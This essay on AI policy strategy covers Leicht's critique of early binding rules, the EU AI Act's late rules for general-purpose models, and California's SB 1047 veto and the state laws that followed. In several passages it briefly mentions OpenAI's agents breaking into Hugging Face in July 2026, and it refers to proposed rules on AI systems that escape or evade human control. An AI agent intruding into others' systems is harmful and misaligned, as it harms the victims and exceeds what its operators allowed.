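Adding these durations together would overstate the total, because a group can draft while it hires and can use evidence that others have gathered. A group with money but no policy staff will probably need one to two years before it can influence a state bill, and longer for binding federal rules. This rough estimate is based on a handful of cases, several of them successes. Staying ready between windows also costs money. A group that prepares for two years and then loses its funding has to start again, unless its staff take their contacts and drafts somewhere else.

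### Leicht's case against early binding rules

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that safety groups had wrongly used the window after ChatGPT to press for binding rules on technology that did not yet exist, such as models that could assist large cyberattacks or systems that could escape their users. Leicht accepted that the evidence for the risks was strong but objected on political grounds. Such rules immediately burden companies with paperwork and reporting duties, while the benefits come later and consist largely of accidents that don't happen, which makes the rules easy to campaign against.

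Leicht also thought that early warnings could damage the credibility of later ones. Policy groups usually hedge their claims in writing, but an official who meets them briefly may remember only the worst scenario. His example is the risk that AI could help someone make a pathogen. Some officials came away more alarmed than the evidence justified, and safety groups that had stressed the danger lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited.

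In his view, the groups should have put more effort into building, funding and protecting public bodies such as the AI safety institutes. Britain created its institute quickly, announcing a £100 million taskforce in April 2023 and turning it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Companies had little reason to fight a body that imposed few costs on them. Once running, an institute can hire experts and gain officials' trust, which shortens the lead time for the next window and gives its recommendations weight when that window opens.

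The American institute shows the limits of this strategy. It grew out of the Biden administration's work on AI safety, and Leicht warned in 2024 that the threat to Biden's executive order on AI also endangered the institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new tasks, which included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The staff's expertise was still useful to the government, but a safety group could no longer assume that the institute shared its aims. Leicht had recommended writing such bodies into law, which would have given them some protection. But that also requires a vote, and a bipartisan Senate bill to do it for the American institute got through committee in 2024 and went no further.

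Leicht's claim that early bills created their own opposition is harder to assess. Opponents organised after the bills appeared, but they would probably have done so whenever someone proposed serious duties for large technology companies, which already employed lobbyists who would notice. Waiting might only have postponed their opposition. He is more convincing when he says that opponents are more effective the second time, because they know one another and have tested their arguments, though a group that waits also gives up the chance to practise.

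Later events weaken the argument that the rules were premature. Leicht's essay appeared in December 2024, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nineteen months later. If passing a law and putting it into effect takes around two years, a proposal on autonomous systems made in 2024 would have been roughly on time or slightly late. This doesn't refute his political point, because legislators in 2024 could not have foreseen the break-in. But legislators may have to propose rules before a technology exists if the rules are to be in force when it arrives.

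Leicht says his advice assumes that AI becomes dangerous fairly gradually, with smaller accidents that make the risk visible before the largest ones. If danger arrives abruptly, there may be no better moment to wait for, and he agrees that his argument is then less persuasive. He also says that people who thought 2023 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. In his 2025 essay, he puts more weight on the possibility that the first AI accident will be catastrophic, and says that waiting for a wake-up call is not a very compelling strategy.

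The July break-in is some evidence for the gradual picture, since it was serious without being a catastrophe, but one accident can't show that others like it will come before a much larger one. People who expect sudden jumps in what AI can do will still think Leicht's approach risks too much. The disagreement is more about how AI will develop than about how politics works.

### Blueprints or persuasion

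Jess Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks that while governments aren't interested, safety groups can usefully draft rules that can't pass yet and keep them ready for a change of government or an AI accident. Alongside this, she recommends making a better public case for AI safety and developing policies that also serve goals governments already have. Her examples of such policies include planning for AI-related emergencies and improving officials' ability to monitor what AI systems can do. The monitoring work is close to what Leicht wanted from the institutes, and Whittlestone points out that it could appeal to a government mainly concerned with innovation or national security.

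Blueprints take few resources to write, and the PATRIOT Act shows that governments use existing text in a crisis. But a blueprint that nobody has criticised has not been through softening up. When interest is low, officials have little reason to read a draft and companies have little reason to say what they would accept, so the quiet periods that leave the most time for writing may provide the least useful feedback. AI blueprints also go out of date quickly, since a rule that covers models above a certain amount of computing power may cover the wrong models two years later. Somebody has to keep revising the text, and emergency planning may help by giving the drafters a reason to keep meeting officials.

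Some people who run AI advocacy groups think that the field already has enough proposals and that persuasion is now the bottleneck. They point to basic measures that experts have recommended for years and governments have not required, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder to buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. They say that many senior officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of advanced AI. They estimate that US AI governance employs more than three researchers for every advocate, and they want funders to change that ratio, which would bring money to groups like theirs. Some declare this interest openly, but it is still a reason to look for independent evidence.

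According to guidance reproduced in Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows*, research that only defines a problem is less likely to succeed than research combined with advocacy for a proposal attached to that problem. Industry is also much better represented in meetings with officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 were with civil society groups. A count of meetings can't show what anyone learned or decided, but an official who mostly hears from companies will know their objections best.

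Persuasion is slow, however. In field experiments published in 2020, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced voters' prejudice against unauthorised immigrants and transgender people by around 0.08 standard deviations, a small effect that lasted for months. Such results may justify repeating the conversation many times, as advocates believe, but repetition is expensive, and a minister's adviser is in a very different position from a voter at the front door. Leicht's account of politicians who now consider themselves informed suggests that each conversation achieves less than it would have in 2023.

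Whether research or persuasion is the bottleneck depends on the proposal. A requirement to report serious AI incidents needs fairly little new science, so more advocates would probably help. A requirement to test whether a model would evade human control depends on tests that researchers are still developing, and an advocate who wins over a committee will soon be asked how they work. The Commons Library guidance supports more advocacy for a proposal linked to both a problem and a political opportunity. If an official becomes worried about AI and asks a group what to do, the group gains little unless it has an answer.

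### Preparing early and demanding rules early

Leicht, Whittlestone and the advocates of persuasion all want work to begin before the next window opens. Leicht wants public bodies with trusted experts, Whittlestone wants drafted rules and emergency plans, and the advocates want officials who already understand why an accident matters. A group could do all of this without asking any legislature for a binding rule this year. Leicht's criticism applies to demanding such rules early, so someone who fully accepts it still has reason to hire a lawyer and start meeting officials now.

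The two activities are harder to separate in practice, because Kingdon counted introducing bills as part of softening up. Drafters can learn from a failed bill which clauses legislators dislike and which opponents will compromise, which is hard to learn from a paper. The same bill can also unite opponents, as Leicht fears. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the bill would cost companies and how publicly its supporters fight for it.

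A cautious group could get some of the feedback at lower risk by circulating a draft among committee staff, giving evidence at a hearing or proposing a narrow reporting rule in a smaller state. It would learn less than from a full legislative fight, since companies tend to reveal their strongest objections only when a bill might pass. Somebody has to discover those objections if a proposal will eventually need a majority against organised opposition, and a group that has avoided every early fight may not hear them until the window is open.

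## The EU AI Act and the late addition of general-purpose models

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which other companies can build into their own products. The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 had a chapter on them. Several public drafts, and records of who lobbied over them, show how much anyone gained by starting early, although ChatGPT's release between those dates can make the chapter look like the result of a lucky policy window.

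Three institutions make an EU law of this kind. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, and the elected European Parliament each amend it and adopt their own version. Negotiators from all three then settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues. A different member state chairs the Council every six months. The government in the chair, called the presidency, drafts the compromises that the others discuss, so anyone trying to influence the Council has new officials to persuade after each change.

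### The drafts before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its use. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk (2026) contrasts software that screens job applicants, which would face strict duties, with a spam filter, which would not. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could help with either task, but the proposal had no category for it. Uuk worked on the Act for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. He says that the institute and others warned about this gap in the August 2021 public consultation.

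Anyone could respond to the consultation, but the Commission had already published its text, so the important readers were the governments and members of Parliament who could now amend it. The consultation had received 304 responses by the closing date, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. In one of them, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), the Future of Life Institute asked the EU to take account of future risks as well as present ones. It cited sentences in which GPT-3 linked Muslims with violence, according to the summary in *Literature note on Future of Life*. Cambridge researchers including Clarke and Jess Whittlestone also responded, with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021).

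The first proposed change was an exemption for general-purpose systems. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of 2021 and received written comments from 18 member states, according to a Council of the EU progress report. In November it proposed a new Article 52a, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces. Under this article, putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself trigger any duty under the Act. Duties would arise only when somebody used the system for a high-risk purpose. Uuk rightly calls the Slovenian text the earliest hint that these models might need their own treatment.

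France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes a May text that deleted Article 52a and brought into scope any general-purpose system that might have a high-risk use. Its developer would have to meet some of the high-risk duties and help companies building on it meet theirs. Member states discussed the text on 17 May, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported. Any government could still object, and parliamentary committees were drafting their own amendments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). In a companion paper, the Future of Life Institute (2022) argued for duties before and after release, because a flaw in one general-purpose system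 could spread to many products.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, according to documents that Perrigo (2023) obtained under freedom of information for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The official record describes them as worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. It also asked them to scrap an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes how Google and Microsoft also lobbied against including general-purpose AI. Companies rarely spend effort opposing a provision that has no chance of passing, so this is fairly good evidence that the issue was under serious consideration months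 before ChatGPT came out.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for ChatGPT to have had much influence. Governments accepted that makers of general-purpose systems should have some duties but put off deciding which. According to *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022), the Commission would decide how the high-risk rules applied to general-purpose systems in an implementing act, a detailed regulation made after the law has passed. This would have given lobbyists a second chance to argue over every duty.

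### Parliament's version

Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so its members could still rewrite any part of the proposal. They had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) says that ChatGPT sped up the debate. In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that could write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would catch many activities that were not risky at all.

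March was also the busiest month for lobbyists. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings about AI, including four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. From January to mid-October they registered 277, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations and about a tenth with civil society groups. Members of Parliament don't have to release records of what was said, but the Commission does. According to its minutes of a March meeting, Microsoft asked for rules on applications and not on the underlying technology.

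By June, Parliament had replaced the blanket high-risk label with separate duties for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported the new category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, read the company's 2022 paper for him and concluded, "They got what they asked for".

OpenAI asked the EU not to automatically classify general-purpose models as high-risk, and the final Act did not, but it is harder to show that the company's lobbying was the reason. Conservatives in Parliament had the same objection, and a label designed for things like hiring software and medical devices fits a chatbot badly. OpenAI said that policymakers had invited its comments. The records do show that the company had put its case to officials before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. Early preparation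 helped the opponents of strict rules as well as their supporters.

The text Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 was still demanding. As the Berkman Klein Center's *The EU AI Act* explains, companies would have to find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before releasing any foundation model. They would also have to limit its energy use and register it in an EU database. Makers of generative models would need safeguards against illegal content and a published summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament wrote these requirements into the law, whereas the Council had left the details to the Commission.

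### Six months of closed negotiations

From June, only the three institutions' negotiators could change the text, so an outside group had to persuade one of them or a national government. Much was still undecided. A Council of the EU note on foundation models, prepared for the fourth trilogue in October, contained only "landing zones", which described possible outcomes without draft wording.

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several companies' position papers from the Swedish government. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that a company had not put on the market. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when somebody deployed them for high-risk uses. Both asked negotiators to drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent a 134-page table, more detailed than most charities could afford to produce. It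 set out the three institutions' versions of the law, with Meta's preferred wording in the column for the final agreement.

In October, negotiators considered a top tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by outside auditors. On 13 October, Microsoft sent governments a revised position saying that the Act should cover only the most capable models. News of the tier came out four days later, so groups that learned about it from the press did so after Microsoft had already sent its position. A few days later, Google asked negotiators to reject the tier altogether.

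Then France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported on their joint paper, which proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* adds that the codes would have bound only the companies that signed up. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue. With European elections due in June 2024, the whole Act was at risk.

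France had proposed duties for general-purpose AI systems in 2022, but by 2023 it had its own AI company to protect. Mistral AI was founded that May and raised €105 million within four weeks. Its advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister when the French presidency drafted its 2022 text. He wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European ones, and he helped organise an open letter against them from about 150 companies.

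The evidence about the German company Aleph Alpha is more indirect. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the three governments had changed course under pressure from their domestic AI companies. Germany's economics minister, Robert Habeck, said at a meeting with diplomats and industry that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. His remark is consistent with Aleph Alpha having influenced him, but a minister could easily hold that view without any lobbying.

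Mistral was founded two years after the Commission's proposal and only seven months before the deal, but it had a former minister, plenty of money and a government that wanted it to succeed. These advantages seem to have made up for its late start, which suggests that lateness may not be the main reason late arrivals lose. A charity founded in the same month with the same number of staff would probably have had no effect on the text.

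Spain held the Council presidency that autumn and needed the member states' ambassadors to agree to any offer to Parliament. In a 28 November note to them, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), Spain presented a compromise with "only very limited obligations". It also asked whether they would accept an exemption for open-source models, whose makers publish them for others to download and modify. By 6 December, the exemption was in the draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). Negotiators reached a deal two days later, after talks that the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) calls a three-day marathon.

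### What the deal weakened

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the final requirements as "somewhat relaxed" compared with Parliament's. The main difference is that Parliament gave every provider risk duties, while the final law reserves them for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. (A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market.)

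| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks | Duty on every foundation model provider | Duty only for models with systemic risk |
| Independent experts | One suggested way to find risks | Optional for providers; the Commission can appoint them for its own evaluations |
| Registration | Every model, in an EU database | Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk |
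| Energy | Providers limit its use | Providers document its use |
| Illegal content | Generative models need safeguards | No separate duty |
| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material, for generative models | Summary of all training content, plus a copyright policy |
| Serious incidents | No reporting duty specific to these models | Reporting duty for models with systemic risk |
| Open-source models | Same duties as others | No documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk |

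Some of the final rules are stricter than Parliament's. The summary of training data covers more material and more models, and providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. They must also carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

One rule even got tighter in the last ten days before the deal. Under the Spanish draft of 28 November, the Act would presume that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs). The deal lowered the threshold to 10^25. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had passed 10^25 and no public model had reached 10^26. But the draft would also have required model evaluations from every provider, while the final law requires them only for models with systemic risk.

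The companies' results were just as mixed. OpenAI kept general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category, and Microsoft got providers' duties that don't mention independent experts. Google failed to stop the top tier. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the copyright disclosure, but it survived. Google and Microsoft also wanted the transparency rules for AI-generated content to exclude text, but the final duty to mark such content covers text.

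France, Germany and Italy wanted codes without sanctions. Codes play a large part in the final law, but the Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The open-source exemption also suited Mistral, which publishes many of its models. Gstrein and colleagues mention rumours that negotiators included the exemption to favour European companies. These rumours are weak evidence, although the timing is consistent with them.

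### Whether ChatGPT opened the window

The Berkman Klein Center calls the timing fortunate. ChatGPT exposed a gap in the proposal while Parliament was still deliberating, and the EU filled it. On this account, ChatGPT's release created the opportunity, and the Act would have been outdated from the start if OpenAI had waited until 2024. Uuk disagrees. He says people had identified the problem in 2021 and ChatGPT only made it politically impossible to ignore. He took part in the early work, so he has an interest in thinking it mattered.

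The Council had agreed to some duties for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT could have influenced it, so the final law would probably have covered them anyway. Without ChatGPT, however, those duties would probably have depended on high-risk uses, and the Commission would have decided the details later. The 2022 drafts show no sign of a separate regime requiring adversarial testing and incident reports for the most capable models. That regime came out of Parliament's work in 2023 and the trilogues that followed, when ministers and executives were talking about AI every week.

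If nobody had raised the issue before November 2022, Parliament would surely still have reacted to ChatGPT. But the Council might have entered the trilogues with Slovenia's exemption as its position, and when France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules in November 2023, they could have defended what governments had already agreed. Instead, they had to retreat from a position they had supported a year earlier. This is a guess, but it is probably the best argument that the early work made a difference.

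The early groups also had some influence on the wording. The Future of Life Institute (2023) asked negotiators to treat foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI, and the final law uses that single category. Several lawyers and officials also wanted simpler definitions, so the institute deserves only part of the credit.

In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT changed the problem stream, and the people who had been drafting since 2021 had filled the policy stream. Neither development could have produced a law this quickly without a bill already before Parliament. The Commission had proposed that bill for other reasons, and nobody working on general-purpose models could control when it reached a vote.

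### What a group arriving in 2024 could still change

Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May. A group that began work in January 2024 had almost no chance of amending the agreed text. It could no longer restore Parliament's risk duties for smaller models or the safeguards against illegal content.

Much of the practical detail was still missing, however. Gstrein and colleagues say it looks as if legislators at some point stopped considering technical details and simply gave the authorities the means to investigate the largest models. The Act requires providers of those models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it hardly explains what a good assessment involves. It leaves that to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the law.

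The Commission's new AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, accepted applications to help draft the Code from 30 July to 25 August 2024. Groups had to notice the call during the European summer holidays, but they did not need a minister's support to join. The process had nearly a thousand participants, according to Uuk. Independent experts led the drafting and revised the text after rounds of written comments, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

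Drafting the Code gave latecomers from technical AI safety a better opportunity than the legislative fight had. A group with no lobbyist in Brussels could still contribute, because the drafters needed to know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and its staff could tell them. The Code, which Microsoft signed, also revived an idea that the company had kept out of the providers' duties in 2023. Under the Safety and Security chapter, companies agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions such as when they can't find anyone qualified.

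Companies still had advantages. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that Meta's chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign the Code without significant changes, and that Google cast doubt on its participation. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes the finding that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process". Because the Code is voluntary, the drafters had to worry about companies refusing to sign, whereas a charity's threat to walk out would have had much less effect.

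More than twenty companies signed the Code, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. The Code also can't create duties that have no basis in the law, so even a group with good arguments could not have used it to extend the rules to smaller models.

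Technical standards are harder to influence. They will eventually serve much of the Code's purpose, and private standards bodies write them in committees that the public can't easily follow. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that the work takes hours every week and that large companies have whole teams for it. The same person said that consultants can join without disclosing their clients, and called the process "so captured" that the results would not reflect the spirit of the Act. This is one person's view from 2023, and it may be too gloomy. But a newcomer would still have to put in those hours for years, with little publicity to show its funders.

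The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a company to reduce a risk and have a model removed from the market. Officials have a lot of choice about which models to examine and what evidence to accept, and the Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law. In April 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) was still negotiating which authority should supervise systems built on a provider's own model, as part of talks on amendments that delayed the high-risk duties.

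Uuk reports that shortly before enforcement began, the AI Office had more than 125 staff and a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise it and warn it about systemic risks. Panel members cannot have ties to AI providers, which makes the panel one of the few parts of this process that exclude companies. An evaluator who started after the Act passed could still supply the tests that the AI Office uses, or the evidence that leads it to investigate a model. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the AI Office still had some of these choices to make at the end of 2026.

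## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed its veto

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, with fines based on what a model had cost to train. The legislature passed it in August 2024, the month the EU AI Act came into force, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Two months later, Leicht listed it first among the things that had gone wrong since ChatGPT. By the end of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the same subject, and Newsom was recommending a stronger shutdown power than the one in SB 1047.

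### What the bill would have required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. No released model was thought to be that large yet, so the bill would have applied to the next generation of models, from perhaps half a dozen companies.

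The bill targeted "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would have been a serious crime. The term excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

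Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, and the developer would have had to publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

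The bill also banned developers from releasing or using a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was probably its strongest requirement, because a developer could complete all the paperwork and still break the law.

The bill would have required developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from January 2026. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and could not have punished employees or contractors who took concerns to the authorities. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

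Only the Attorney General could sue for penalties. If a violation harmed someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

### How it changed between February and August

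Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of his plan in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Legislators then amended the bill at least nine times, based on the versions in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

The early text relied on a "positive safety determination". According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, this meant a reasonable belief that a model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. This was a demanding standard for a model that had not yet been built, and the final bill dropped it. The $100 million minimum was also added later, to reassure start-ups.

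The largest changes came in August, several of them at the request of the AI company Anthropic. Legislators removed the threat of perjury charges for false statements to the state. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases. They also limited the largest penalties to violations that had caused harm or were about to. The bill originally created a state division to oversee the companies, but legislators gave that job to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

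Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Leicht says the bill's other critics, from academics who favour open-source AI to smaller companies, largely kept opposing it despite substantive concessions.

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly approved the final text by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. Opposition in the Senate had grown over the summer even as the bill became weaker. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which means 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received. California's legislature had not overridden a governor for more than forty years.

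### The arguments on each side

Supporters of SB 1047 included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The centre's political arm worked on the bill with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it.

Wiener mainly argued, as quoted by Engadget, that governments tend to wait for technology to do harm and then regret it. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he also said the bill would only turn promises into law, since large AI companies had already committed to much of what it required. This was a good reply to anyone who called the safety tests impossible. But companies make voluntary promises partly because they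 can drop or reinterpret them, so they had reason to object when the bill attached penalties.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate catastrophic risk so that companies would not face different rules in each state. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as the industry's global hub.

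The innovation argument was weak for start-ups training their own models, since hardly any could spend $100 million on one. It was stronger for start-ups and academics who build on models that larger companies give away. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. The bill only partly addressed this concern. Its shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to recall a model from other people's computers. But the duty to take reasonable care also covered modified copies, and a company that had published its model would have struggled to know in advance what a court would expect.

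That uncertainty was, I think, the best objection to the whole bill.

Engineers had no agreed way to show that a model was safe enough, so developers and auditors would have had to guess at the standard until a judge set one.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and said that a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. But he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even a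 large model's most basic functions.

Wiener replied that the message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports. Newsom's later decisions also cast doubt on his main reason. SB 53, which he signed a year later, again singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of where companies deployed them. It left out the ban on risky releases, the audits, the shutdown duty and the heavy penalties, which were more likely what he objected to. Twelve days before the veto, he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers.

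In Kingdon's terms, SB 1047 failed in the politics stream, where one person, Governor Newsom, vetoed it. There had been no disaster to establish the problem, but Newsom said plainly that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. The bill was a detailed proposal that had been through months of what Kingdon calls "softening up" and had won majorities in both houses. The policy stream's weakness was that prominent experts disagreed in public, which gave Newsom a respectable reason to ask for more study.

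Lateness explains very little of SB 1047's defeat. The bill's supporters had a text, a sponsor and a coalition before most legislators had thought about the subject. Two more years of preparation might have won over some academics but could not have produced reliable tests for models that did not exist.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading researchers, including Li, who had opposed the bill, to help the state write better rules. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments, and released the final version in June. The report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured assessment by outside experts.

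Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the governor's experts had published their report. The bill initially contained two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. He added safety plans and incident reports in July, after the experts had endorsed the idea. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) later described it as building on the experts' recommendations.

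SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and can be fined if they don't follow it. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some models, and that SB 53 has neither.

SB 53 quickly became a model for New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, the state's legislature passed a stricter bill that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million, but it kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, much shorter than California's 15 days. The law takes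 effect in January 2027.

The text of SB 53 made an AI safety law possible in California, but it also gave New York Governor Kathy Hochul a reason to weaken a stronger bill. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed that bill or signed something closer to what the legislature had passed.

### Audits return in Illinois

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws, but SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law also sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

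Illinois also requires three of the smaller measures in SB 1047: an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns, monthly updates to anyone who raises one, and quarterly summaries for company directors.

The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to anintent (2026), a website that cites NBC News. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to Particle News, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work. Much the same complaints contributed to the veto of SB 1047, but this time the best-known AI companies were not making them.

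Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, a few days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in did not prompt the return of mandatory audits. They returned 21 months after Newsom's veto, without the kind of focusing event that advocates often think they need.

The Illinois audits are narrower than those in SB 1047, which would have checked compliance with all of the bill's safety duties, including reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Illinois auditors mainly check whether a company keeps its own published commitments, so a company could pass by following a weak plan.

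The table compares SB 1047 with the laws that came after it.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (2025) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) | SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Written before training; edited copy published | Large developers publish and follow a framework | Large developers publish and follow a framework | Large developers publish and follow a framework | None |
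| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors; anonymous channel | Employees | None | Employees; anonymous channel and state hotline | None |
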